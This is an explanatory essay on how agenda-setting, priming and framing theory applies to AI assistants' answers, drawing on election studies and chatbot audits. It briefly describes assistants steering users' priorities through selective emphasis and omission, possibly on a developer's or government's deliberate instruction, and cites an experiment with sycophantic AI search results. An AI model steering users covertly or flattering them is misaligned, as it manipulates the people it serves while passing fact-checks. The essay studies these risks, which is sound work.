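# Agenda-setting, priming and framing in AI assistant answers

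## What the three theories say and how an assistant composes an answer

Agenda-setting, priming and framing are three theories from communication science about how media influence people through selection and emphasis. Agenda-setting is about which issues people consider important, priming is about the criteria they use to judge a politician or a policy, and framing is about how they understand an issue they have already encountered. Researchers developed these theories by studying newspapers and television. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini some of the questions they once took to those media, and every reply puts some things first and leaves others out.

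In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the world is too large and complicated for anyone to know directly, so people act on "the pictures in our heads", many of which the press supplies. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen put the idea in its best-known form, writing that the press often fails when it tries to dictate opinions but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) recounts that researchers since the 1940s had come to believe that media mostly reinforced existing attitudes, and that by the 1970s many found this view frustrating. Cohen's distinction allowed for a press with little power over what people concluded but a great deal over which subjects they thought about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it among voters in Chapel Hill,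 North Carolina, in 1968, and the theory of agenda-setting dates from their study.

### A question about a housing bill

Suppose a state legislature is debating a bill that would let landowners build six-storey apartment buildings near railway stations. Local news has led with rents for a month. When a pollster asks residents to name the state's most important problem, more of them name housing than before. Housing has gained salience, or prominence, first in the coverage and then in residents' minds. An agenda is a set of issues in order of salience. News outlets have one, the public has one, and an assistant's answers, taken together, have one too. Agenda-setting is the transfer of issue salience from a source to its audience, and it can happen without changing anyone's view of the bill.

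The pollster next asks how well the governor is doing. If residents now judge her more on housing and less on crime, that is priming, which Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder defined as "changes in the standards that people use to make political evaluations". Some researchers treat priming as an extension of agenda-setting over time. An issue that comes to mind easily when people are asked about the state's problems also comes to mind easily when they rate the governor.

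Now a resident asks an assistant what the bill would do. The answer might state that 90% of tenants near the stations would keep their homes, or that 10% would lose them. Wording the same information in different ways is called equivalence framing, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in their experiments. The answer might also spend most of its length on rents, or most of it on traffic. Stressing some relevant considerations over others is called emphasis framing. It fits Robert Entman's definition of framing, which Weaver, McCombs and Shaw quote in *Agenda-Setting Research*. Entman says that to frame is to pick out certain sides of a situation and make them prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy.

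An answer uses episodic framing if it presents the housing problem through one evicted family, and thematic framing if it uses ten years of rents and building permits. If a neighbour then hands the resident a leaflet about traffic jams, the leaflet carries a counterframe, which stresses considerations on the opposite side.

Scheufele and Tewksbury object that the boundary of emphasis framing is unclear. A text about financial risks and a text about social consequences differ in content as well as presentation. If researchers call that difference framing, they argue, the term covers most of what anyone would call persuasion and stops being useful. Their objection is fair, and it is a good reason to write down exactly what each effect changes.

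### Judgement as a weighted sum

A simple formula does most of that work. A person's overall judgement, A, is

A = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where each i is a consideration, a single reason or fact that bears on the matter. The value vᵢ records how the consideration counts, positive in favour and negative against, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives it. The weights add up to one, so a gain for one consideration is a loss for the rest. Political scientists, Dennis Chong and James Druckman among them, took the formula over from expectancy-value models of attitude in psychology.

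Suppose a resident cares about three effects of the bill: it would lower rents (+4), bring more traffic (−3) and push out some existing tenants (−2). The numbers are only illustrative. She might read any one of four answers.

| The answer she reads | Rents | Traffic | Displaced tenants | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers everything evenly | 0.40 × 4 | 0.40 × −3 | 0.20 × −2 | 0 |
| Dwells on rents | 0.60 × 4 | 0.25 × −3 | 0.15 × −2 | +1.35 |
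| Never mentions the tenants | 0.50 × 4 | 0.50 × −3 | absent | +0.50 |
| Argues that traffic would barely grow | 0.40 × 4 | 0.40 × −1 | 0.20 × −2 | +0.80 |

The answer that dwells on rents changes only the weights within one issue. Omitting the tenants removes a term from the sum, unless the resident has heard about them elsewhere and can add the term back herself. (Keeping a whole issue off an agenda, or burying it deep in one, is called agenda-cutting.) The argument about traffic is persuasion in the strict sense because it changes a value, in this case what she believes the bill would do.

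Agenda-setting and priming also change weights, but across issues. Suppose the resident scores the governor at +3 on housing and −2 on crime. With weights of 0.3 for housing and 0.7 for crime, her overall rating is −0.5. After a month of housing news, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.4, which would raise her rating to +1.0 even though her scores on the two issues haven't changed.

People sometimes describe all of these effects as influence "without changing opinions". The phrase best fits agenda-setting, which changes how people rank issues. It fits framing poorly, because framing can change a person's stated opinion even when her belief about each separate consideration stays the same. A resident who reads the even answer would tell a pollster that she is undecided, but if she then read the rent-heavy answer, she would say that she supports the bill.

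In real cases, unlike in the table, a value can change together with the weights. Three paragraphs on rents may also convince her that rents would fall further than she had supposed. To tell the two changes apart, a researcher has to measure beliefs and their importance separately, rather than record only the final judgement.

The concern about AI assistants follows from the rows on emphasis and omission, where neither answer need contain a false sentence. Current checks on chatbots mostly look for false sentences. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools on voters' questions and found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anyone with the official calendar can catch a wrong registration deadline. But an accurate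 answer about the housing bill that omits the tenants would pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check and still move some readers towards support. If an assistant gives very many people such answers, all leaning the same way, the result is steering, which means moving users' beliefs or priorities in a consistent direction, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer or government with control over the system could steer users on purpose and deny it by pointing out that each sentence is true.

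### Accessibility and applicability

The formula does not explain why a weight changes. Scheufele and Tewksbury, building on earlier work by Vincent Price and Tewksbury, distinguish accessibility, which is how easily something comes to mind, from applicability, which is whether it seems relevant to the matter at hand. They attribute agenda-setting and priming to accessibility. On this account, a month of rent stories affects priorities because of the time and attention the subject received, more or less regardless of what the stories contained. They attribute framing to applicability. In their example, a news story ties tax policy to unemployment, and readers then think it sensible to judge taxes by their effect on jobs.

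Similarly, an assistant's answer about the housing bill might point out that the town cannot hire teachers because they cannot afford to live there. A resident who had never connected building rules with schools would then consider schools when judging the bill, though she previously gave them no weight. This is somewhat different from giving more weight to something she already considered.

Several predictions follow from the distinction. Accessibility should fade as people encounter other issues, while a belief that two things belong together should last until the person encounters information against it. Mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, but a frame probably works only if the reader pays attention (Scheufele and Tewksbury offer this as speculation and call the early evidence mixed). A frame will also fail if it relies on a concept that the reader lacks and the text does not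 supply. The two processes depend on each other, because people rarely use an irrelevant idea, however fresh it is in their minds, and are far more likely to use a relevant one if it is also fresh.

On these premises, an assistant seems better able to frame an issue than to set an agenda. A user who has typed a question will probably pay attention to the reply, and can ask what an unfamiliar concept means. But one reply about housing provides much less exposure to the issue than a month of headlines, and any accessibility it creates should fade quickly unless the user keeps returning to the subject. This is an inference from a theory of news and needs to be tested on assistants.

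McCombs has disputed this division, arguing that framing is a second level of agenda-setting. Weaver and colleagues argue that journalists have room for only a few aspects of any issue or candidate, so coverage contains an agenda of attributes as well as an agenda of issues, and audiences learn both. Critics reply that many frames are arguments. "Guns deter crime", for example, is hard to describe as an attribute of gun control in the way that cost might be an attribute of a housing bill. The weighted sum supports McCombs's view for ordinary emphasis, since it treats the weights of issues and attributes the same way. The example of the teachers better supports his critics, because the text gave a reason to connect two subjects.

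### Where emphasis enters an answer

A newspaper's emphasis comes from editors and reporters who choose stories and decide how to play them. An assistant's emphasis has more scattered origins.

The developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. If most of the writing about building rules in that text concerns rents, an answer about the housing bill will tend to bring up rents even if the user doesn't mention them. The text includes news articles, so some intermedia agenda-setting, the influence of one information source's agenda on another's, can happen before any user asks anything.

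Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies by people or other models. This stage does much to shape habits such as offering both sides, putting benefits before drawbacks or declining to recommend a candidate. If the raters happened to prefer replies that open with economic effects, the model would learn to open that way, even if no one intended a slant. Post-training produces the default answer, which is what an assistant says when nobody has instructed it to take a side.

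An operator, a company that builds a product on the model, can then add standing instructions that the user usually does not see. A property website might tell its assistant to mention new housing supply whenever building rules come up. The resident asking about the bill would no longer get the default answer and might have no way of knowing.

Many assistants also search for documents while they compose a reply, a step called retrieval. The sources they use can change quickly and drastically even when the user's question stays nearly the same. Princeton researchers had about 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions through their own accounts during the 2026 midterm campaign, and repeated the exercise with 167 users about a week after the vote. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that 78% of the questions seeking voting advice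 drew citations to Democracy Works before the election, and none did afterwards. Democracy Works is an official source of voting information that OpenAI had integrated into ChatGPT. The researchers had put the later questions in the past tense, and a voting guide has an obvious reason to disappear once voting ends, so the change need not reflect an editorial decision.

An assistant's answer also depends on the conversation that precedes it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) reports that Yale researchers watched about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly put their own election questions to four assistants in October 2026. When users asked which candidate to choose without having described any political views, only Grok recommended one with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT gave a recommendation in 79% of conversations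 and Claude in 40%. The researchers also noticed that an assistant's questions affected what users disclosed, which in turn affected later recommendations. If an assistant asks the resident whether rents or traffic matter more to her, it has narrowed the considerations to two, and the displaced tenants may never come up.

Stored memory carries earlier conversations into new ones. The Princeton team sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, to separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers to the same question. Two AI models rated the partisan slant of each answer without information about the memory setting. In the post-election round, memory made a difference of 0.16 standard deviations beyond the ordinary variation. The lean towards the user's own party was 0.08 standard deviations, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical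 significance (p = .07). CITP Blog presents these numbers as preliminary. They suggest that memory alters answers slightly, at least on the fixed questions the team sent.

The comparison was possible because users can switch memory off, which they cannot do with training data. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, said that outsiders have trouble knowing what biases might affect the answers because AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources. So the stages that affect every user at once are also the hardest for outside researchers to isolate.

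### How many people ask

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide used them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents named AI as their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026* (2026), using the same data, noted no rise in Britain or the United States. The most common use was asking a follow-up question about the news, which 42% of users reported.

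US estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots and that 13% use them to get news. When Pew Research Center asked in August 2025 how often people get news this way, 9% said often or sometimes and another 16% said rarely. The two questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

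The same difficulty affects the midterm surveys. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), conducted between 12 and 18 October, three weeks before the vote, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for election information. Three-quarters of that group wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Earlier in the year, pollsters asked looser questions and got larger numbers. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reported a May poll by Change Research in which 15% of registered voters, but only 9% of those undecided between the parties, said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves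 about politics, so a large minority did at least occasionally.

Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* reports that the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic organisation, found that 25% of Americans had used chatbots to learn about candidates, up from 14% two weeks before. This figure should be treated with caution because it is three times Pew's, and the news summary gives no question wording that would explain the gap. In an older British survey of 2,499 people, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the July 2024 general election.

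More people probably see AI answers in search results than by going to an assistant. Six in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In the Change Research poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, though nobody knows how many of those searches will produce a summary. Across 27 markets, 9% of people use standalone chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original source. That is fewer than half of the chatbot users, and the rest usually see only the considerations in the answer.

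## How repeated emphasis makes an issue seem important

A newspaper of the 1960s used only about 15% of the material available on a given day, McCombs and Shaw noted in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), so editors had to decide which stories to run, on which page, at what length, and whether to return to them the next day. When editors keep putting an issue near the top of the front page, it begins to look important to readers.

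Repeated coverage could make an issue seem important in two ways. First, it keeps the issue accessible, so after a month of lead stories about housing, readers think of housing before roads. Second, readers may infer that housing matters because editors, who follow events closely, keep leading with it. Raymond Pingree and Elizabeth Stoycheff call this agenda cueing. It works only on people who trust the editors' judgement, whereas accessibility requires only exposure.

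### The Chapel Hill study

In the autumn of 1968, during the presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in five precincts of Chapel Hill. They chose only people who had not definitely decided how to vote, because they expected them to be the most open to campaign information. The interviewers asked them what they thought the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

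During the same weeks, the researchers collected political news from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political information: five newspapers, two newsmagazines and the evening newscasts of NBC and CBS. Coders sorted the news items and the voters' answers into 15 categories and marked each news item as major or minor. A television story was major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was among the first three in the broadcast. A newspaper story was major if it led the front page, or if it ran under a three-column headline and gave at least a third of its length to politics. The researchers could therefore measure both how often an issue appeared in the news and how prominently.

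Researchers often compare two agendas with a rank correlation. Suppose five issues rank as follows in the news and among residents of the state with the housing bill.

| Issue | Rank in the news | Rank among residents | Difference, d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crime | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Schools | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Taxes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Roads | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n issues, the rank correlation is

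ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Identical rankings have a rank correlation of 1, and exactly reversed rankings have one of −1. Five issues can be ranked in only 120 ways, and five of those would give a correlation of 0.9 or more. Chance would therefore produce a correlation that high about 4% of the time, which is a reason to be careful with very high correlations from short lists.

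In Chapel Hill, the correlation between news coverage and voters' priorities was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones. McCombs and Shaw list five main issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. They probably correlated amounts of emphasis rather than ranks, since ranking five issues without ties can only give correlations in steps of 0.1. The correlation for major items differed widely between outlets, at 0.94 for the *Durham Morning Herald* and only 0.30 for *Time*.

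The researchers also checked whether voters had absorbed the priorities of their own side. Forty-five of the 100 leaned towards a candidate. If these voters had mainly followed news about him, their priorities should have matched that news best. But in 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities matched the news as a whole more closely. The candidates emphasised different issues, yet their supporters seem to have learned from the same overall coverage.

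McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that none of this proved the news had set voters' priorities. Editors might have followed their readers' concerns, or both might have been reacting to the Vietnam War and disorder in the cities. They replied that few people see national politics except through the media, that journalists and audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy, and that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill. These arguments are good for foreign policy but weaker for taxes or welfare, where voters have experiences of their own.

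The study also compared voters as a group with coverage as a whole. If 40 residents name only housing, 25 only crime and 15 only schools, the group's ranking can match the newspaper's even though no single resident holds that ranking. To show that news changes individuals, researchers have to follow the same people over time or run experiments on them, as Iyengar and Kinder did with edited newscasts in the 1980s.

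### Randomising the news

An obvious way to test this effect is to choose at random when the press covers an issue, but editors do not normally let outsiders make that choice. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent almost five years persuading them. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs, while their journalists kept control of what they wrote. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar in other news, then chose at random the week in which the articles would run.

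Randomising the date rules out both alternative explanations for the Chapel Hill findings. Readers' interests could not have determined which week the articles ran, and neither could outside events, because breaking news was ineligible. If people discussed the policy area more in the weeks with articles, averaged over many experiments, the articles were the cause.

Across 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, about three extra articles raised the number of Twitter posts in the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day. The effect then declined to roughly zero by the sixth day. Over the week it came to 13,166 additional posts, which King, Schneer and White express as 62.7% of an average day's volume. That is 10.4% of a week's volume, which sounds less dramatic but is still a large effect for three articles in small publications. The number of different people posting also rose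 by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same enthusiasts posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

The experiments measured what people talked about, whereas McCombs and Shaw measured which issues people considered important. Zhang's (2021) Boston University dissertation treats the importance people report in surveys and the issues they raise on social media as two versions of the public agenda, but a person may post about a water scandal without thinking that water is the country's main problem. The experimenters also tended to choose quiet news weeks, when a few articles have less competition.

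Opinions expressed on Twitter moved by 2.3 percentage points in the ideological direction of the articles. Some people may have changed their minds, or different people may simply have chosen to speak. Later work by Anand, King and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, gives some support to the second explanation. They ran four experiments with the German news site Focus Online, varying whether readers saw true or false stories. The stories had large effects on factual knowledge but approximately none on political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

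### How large the effect is

Chapel Hill's correlations were unusually high. Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem pooled similar studies in a 2007 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of a little over 0.5. Luo and colleagues (2019), who covered research from 1972 to 2015, found a similar average. A correlation of 0.5 means that one agenda accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, compared with more than nine-tenths in Chapel Hill. Both meta-analyses support a real association, but averaging correlations does not show what causes it.

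The apparent size of the agenda-setting effect also depends on what researchers compare. Geiß (2022), in *A Matter of Perspective?*, tested agenda-setting in 20 ways on the same data from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, with 21,537 interviews and 24,463 news stories. All 20 tests supported it. News coverage explained up to 27.6% of the variation in how many people named each issue as the country's most important problem when he compared issues in the aggregate. But it explained at most 0.9% of the variation in who switched to naming an issue when he followed individuals from one interview to the next.

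Geiß illustrated the difference with a hypothetical issue that starts at 10% and then gains ten stories in the average person's news diet. The aggregate comparison predicts a rise of 10 to 17 percentage points, while the comparison of individuals over time predicts 2 to 5. Some of the gap probably reflects crude measurement, because each person could name only one problem and had to recall which outlets they had used. But individuals also differ a great deal in how they react to the same coverage, and the smaller numbers are the better guide to how an assistant might affect one user.

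### Need for orientation and personal experience

One reason for those differences is need for orientation, McCombs and David Weaver's term for the desire to understand an unfamiliar situation. It depends on relevance, or whether the matter seems important to the person, and uncertainty, or whether the person feels short of information. A resident who doesn't care about the state election has little need for orientation, however little she knows. If she cares but has already made up her mind, her need is moderate. If she cares and is unsure, her need is greatest, and the theory predicts that she will follow the news more closely and adopt more of its agenda.

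The undecided voters in Chapel Hill were probably closer to this last condition than the electorate as a whole, so the correlations found among them may overstate the effect on everyone else. People who ask an assistant which issues matter in an election are in much the same position, since asking shows that they care and want information.

Agenda-setting is also weaker for issues that people experience themselves. Weaver and colleagues found the clearest evidence of it for issues such as foreign policy and government scandal, which most people know only from the media. A tenant whose rent has gone up by a third already knows that housing is a problem. She can still learn from the news that others have the same trouble, but the coverage has less effect on how important she thinks the problem is.

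Crime is between these extremes because relatively few people experience a serious crime in any year, but nearly everyone hears about some. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while the crime rate was falling. Salma Ghanem's research, which Weaver and colleagues describe, found a correlation of 0.70 between newspaper coverage of crime and public concern over two and a half years. This is better evidence of the effect of coverage than a similar match during a crime wave, when rising crime could itself explain the worry. However, Congress was debating a major crime bill in the same period, and politicians' speeches could have influenced both newspapers and the public.

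The content of the stories mattered as well as their number. The correlation was 0.78 for stories that presented crime as a threat to ordinary people, while distant gang murders didn't seem to worry Texans much. In the German campaign of 1990, reading the tabloid *Bild* was associated with less concern about the problems of the former East Germany, although the paper was covering them more and its stories were full of optimistic predictions. Repetition therefore makes an issue seem important only if the text treats it as a problem, and an assistant that kept mentioning housing to reassure people might reduce their concern.

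Vu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared 16 countries and found that the strength of agenda-setting also varied with people's age, education and ideology, and with their country's economic development and media freedom. A single figure for the agenda-setting effect of either news or assistants would therefore be misleading.

### Which issues search engines and chatbots listed in 2024

Whether assistants can transfer an agenda depends first on whether their answers have one. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the week before both the June 2024 European Parliament election and the November 2024 US presidential election. They used automated browsers, which typed and scrolled at human speed, to query Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 US counties. They also questioned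 Microsoft Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which could not. They collected about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 answers from Copilot and ChatGPT.

None of the questions mentioned a party or revealed a political preference. The European questions included one about the best parties in the European Parliament, and the US questions included one about the issues a voter should care most about. The researchers counted which parties, politicians and issues appeared in the answers, then compared the shares with polls, previous election results and news coverage. If a party's share exceeded all of these, its size or newsworthiness could not easily explain the difference.

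In Google's European results, the radical right's share of political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. The other search engines showed a similar pattern. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. That share fell to 62% without the economy, which counted as a Republican issue in surveys although most voters care about it. The US results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were fairly balanced.

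The language models were more even. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than polls and past results would suggest, but no more than the news did, and it mentioned the Greens more than most of the comparisons would predict. When the researchers asked about American issues, it listed them roughly in proportion to their importance to the population as a whole. Because the number of answers was small, these findings are weak even for the models of 2024 and could be quite wrong about current ones. Damião and colleagues also did not record whether mentions were favourable or hostile.

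ChatGPT's American list shows why an audit of answers cannot by itself measure agenda-setting. If an assistant lists issues in the order the public already ranks them, the two agendas correlate perfectly, but the assistant has not changed the public's overall ranking. At most, it might pull people with unusual priorities towards the average. A list that differs from the public's could change that ranking more, but the correlation will be lower at the start. Researchers have to observe whether users' rankings change after they read the answers.

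### The loss of a shared agenda

For *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025), researchers in Amsterdam surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days. They compared the issues that mattered most to people who got news from conversational agents, such as Google Assistant, with those named by users of social media and news websites. The results did not support their hypotheses about how agents make issues seem important to users. Users of the agents were less likely to agree on the country's most important issues. People who trusted their source, and people who paid attention to the news, agreed more.

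The participants had chosen their own sources, so people with unusual priorities may be more inclined to get news from a voice assistant. A spoken bulletin also differs considerably from a chatbot's reply to a typed question. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a widely used assistant must produce a single public agenda.

The Chapel Hill study's methods could completely miss a fall in agreement about which issue matters most. Suppose that 60% of residents name housing as the main problem, 20% crime, 10% schools, 6% taxes and 4% roads. The chance that two residents picked at random name the same issue is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.42. If the shares became 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18%, the chance would fall to 0.20, but the order of the issues and its rank correlation with the news would stay the same.

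Geiß thinks the media's ability to focus a whole public on the same problems protects against social fragmentation. Legislators also find it easier to act when most of their constituents share a top priority. Geiß's German data do not show a steady decline in the media's ability to focus the public before chatbots arrived. The effects on individuals were strongest in 2009 and weakest in 2013, with 2017 in between.

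News outlets focused the public's attention on the same issues partly because their coverage was similar. In 1968 they relied on the same wire services and broadly agreed about major stories, so Chapel Hill residents who read different papers still met many of the same issues. Readers of a front page also know that their neighbours and the governor have seen it, so they can discuss it without first explaining what it said. The users in King, Schneer and White's experiments could share articles, which must have accounted for some of the increase in posts. Someone who reads an assistant's answer alone doesn't know whether anyone else received the same one.

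### Can consistency replace repetition?

An assistant might give nearly the same answer to a million people, but each of them reads it once. We can compare this with a newspaper by using the assumption Geiß used to weight news stories, that a story has its full effect the next day and loses a fourteenth of that effect each day after. A resident who has read one prominent housing story a day for two weeks has then accumulated the effect of 7.5 full-strength stories (14/14 + 13/14 + … + 1/14). If she has instead read a single answer about housing, she has the effect of one story the next day and half a story a week later. The linear decline is a convenient assumption that hasn't been measured, but any plausible rate of forgetting would leave a large difference.

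Naming the same issue first in every answer can increase an assistant's total effect on public opinion, but not its effect on any one person. Suppose a tenth of a state's residents ask an assistant to name the state's main problems, and one in 25 of those who ask adopts whichever issue comes first in the answer. If the answer always starts with housing, 0.4% of all residents move to housing. If half the answers start with housing and half with crime, most of the movement cancels out. A 0.4% shift would be hard to detect in an opinion poll, but it could matter on a close question or grow as more people asked.

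The comparison with news is closer if an assistant consistently raises the same issue, because someone who uses it several times a day will then encounter that issue repeatedly in answers to different questions. Over a month, a resident might ask why her son's school is short of teachers, why the trains are so full and whether she should take a job in another town. If every reply mentions the housing shortage, she has encountered the issue three times without asking about it. She might take the repetition as a sign that the issue is important, which she would have no reason to do if she had asked about housing directly.

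Damião and colleagues could not have detected an effect of repeated emphasis, because they started a fresh browser for every query and asked only about elections. Researchers could test for it better by asking an assistant ordinary questions on many subjects and counting the public issues it raises unprompted. They could then randomly assign volunteers to versions of the assistant that mention one of those issues more or less often, and ask the volunteers every week what they consider the state's main problem.

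## Who sets the topic when the user asks the question

Newspaper editors choose subjects for their readers, whereas an assistant usually responds to a user's question. A resident who asks about rents has put rents on the agenda herself, so salience passes from her to the assistant instead of the other way round. This reversal is the most serious objection to calling assistants agenda-setters, because a chat log may simply record what already mattered to the user.

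The objection also undermines the most obvious way to study the subject, which is to compare people's priorities with the topics of their conversations. Researchers would find a high correlation, because people who worry about rents ask about rents. The Chapel Hill study had a milder form of this problem, since editors may follow their readers' concerns. With an assistant, the user's concern determines the subject of the answer almost by definition.

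Many users also come to an assistant with a task. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the central figure in these exchanges as a user with "an informational, textual, or procedural problem", and predicts that requests for explanations, summaries and drafts will outnumber political argument. A tenant who wants help with a letter to her landlord, for example, is not asking which of the state's problems matter most.

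Her choice of subject may still come from somewhere else. If she asks the assistant to explain a news story she has just read about rents, the news outlet has already put the issue on her agenda, but the assistant can still affect what she thinks the issue involves.

### What the user fixes and what stays open

Suppose the resident types, "Would the housing bill lower rents in my town?" She has chosen the issue, the bill, the place and one criterion (the level of rents). Although the question is fairly narrow, two accurate answers could differ in all of the following ways.

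| What the assistant still chooses | One accurate answer | Another accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-issue | How many flats builders could add | What happens to tenants in buildings that builders replace |
| Criterion | Rents compared with what they would otherwise be | Rents compared with today's |
| Example | A town where rents fell after a similar law | A town where they kept rising |
| Order | Savings first, disruption last | Disruption first, savings last |
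| Suggested follow-up | An estimate for each station | A list of tenants' legal protections |

The resident's question leaves the assistant to choose a criterion, because "lower" can mean lower than rents would be without the bill or lower than they are today. This choice is easy to overlook because the resident seems to have made it already. Suppose the average rent is $1,000 a month and would reach $1,200 in five years without the bill, or $1,100 with it. With the bill, rents would be $100 lower than without it but $100 higher than today. An assistant could truthfully answer yes or no, depending on which comparison it uses.

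In McCombs's terms, the user has set the issue, but the assistant still sets the agenda of attributes. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a single answer makes someone care about housing, but only a weak reason to doubt that it affects which aspects of housing she thinks about afterwards.

The user's control also depends on how much she specifies. If she asks which issues matter in the state election, she has chosen the election but left the assistant to choose the issues. If she asks what is in the news, the assistant chooses the subject as well. In both cases the assistant's role is close to an editor's, even though the user starts the exchange.

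*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) shows how much can depend on an answer's content when the topic stays the same. The experiment randomly assigned people to read AI search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. It also varied whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with the user. The resulting four groups allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the information from that of the flattery.

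Every participant dealt with the same topic, ranked-choice voting, and the slant of the information selected for them had a strong effect on their attitudes. Sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own, and people who already knew about the topic were less susceptible to both. The experiment is reported in a preprint. Few people have firm views about ranked-choice voting, so the effect would probably be smaller for abortion or immigration. Because the experiment measured only attitudes, it cannot show whether anyone came to see voting systems as more important.

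### The Norwegian campaign of 2025

In a 2026 study of Norway's 2025 election campaign, Stefan Geiß compared how much emphasis chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to each issue, candidate and party. Some of the questions he put to the chatbots were conventional requests for information about the election, while others included personal details such as the user's occupation or ideology.

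For the conventional questions, all three sources gave very similar emphasis to issues and candidates. A voter who asked a chatbot a general question about the campaign therefore got roughly the same agenda as on a news site. Although she started the exchange, her question had little influence on which issues came up.

The main difference was that news media concentrated on the large parties, whereas chatbots gave roughly similar attention to every major party. Equal attention favours small parties relative to their support. An answer that covers eight parties equally gives each 12.5% of the space, whether a party has 30% of the voters or 4%. News media have a reason to focus on large parties, because those parties are more likely to lead a government.

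When the questions contained personal details, the chatbots shifted their emphasis considerably towards issues and parties specific to the question. The objection that the user chose the topic is more persuasive here, because the voter's own words led to the change. But she may have mentioned her job only as background. If a nurse asks what is at stake in the election and the answer is mostly about hospitals, the assistant has inferred her political priorities from her job. A nurse with two children at a struggling school might have preferred to read about education.

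Geiß worries that users and chatbots could together create an entry point into "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity". The nurse reads about hospitals and the parties that campaign on them, then asks her next question about one of those parties. That question gives the chatbot more information about her apparent interests, and its next answer can be even narrower, even if neither she nor the developer wants this result.

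His small survey of voters suggested that chatbots currently have little impact, partly because few people use them for this purpose and partly because those who do mostly ask conventional questions. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) similarly found that 77% of more than 1,000 citizens thought they were unlikely to ask an AI tool for election advice. Adoption might rise without people changing what they ask, in which case chatbots would mostly pass on the news agenda to more people.

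Users could take more control by telling an assistant how to answer, but most don't. In *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025), 937 US adults discussed an assigned topic with ChatGPT in November 2024. The researchers checked the 747 usable conversations for eight prompting strategies, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning, and found that only 19.1% of users tried any of them. About 10% supplied background, 7% asked for references, and fewer than 1% asked ChatGPT to answer as a particular kind of expert.

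Users who tried a strategy tended to be more educated and to lean Democratic, so some users have more control over the answer than others. The study may understate how often people mention their own circumstances, because the researchers chose the topic and asked participants to imagine a social situation. Someone about to lose her flat has more reason to describe her life than someone completing a research task about highways.

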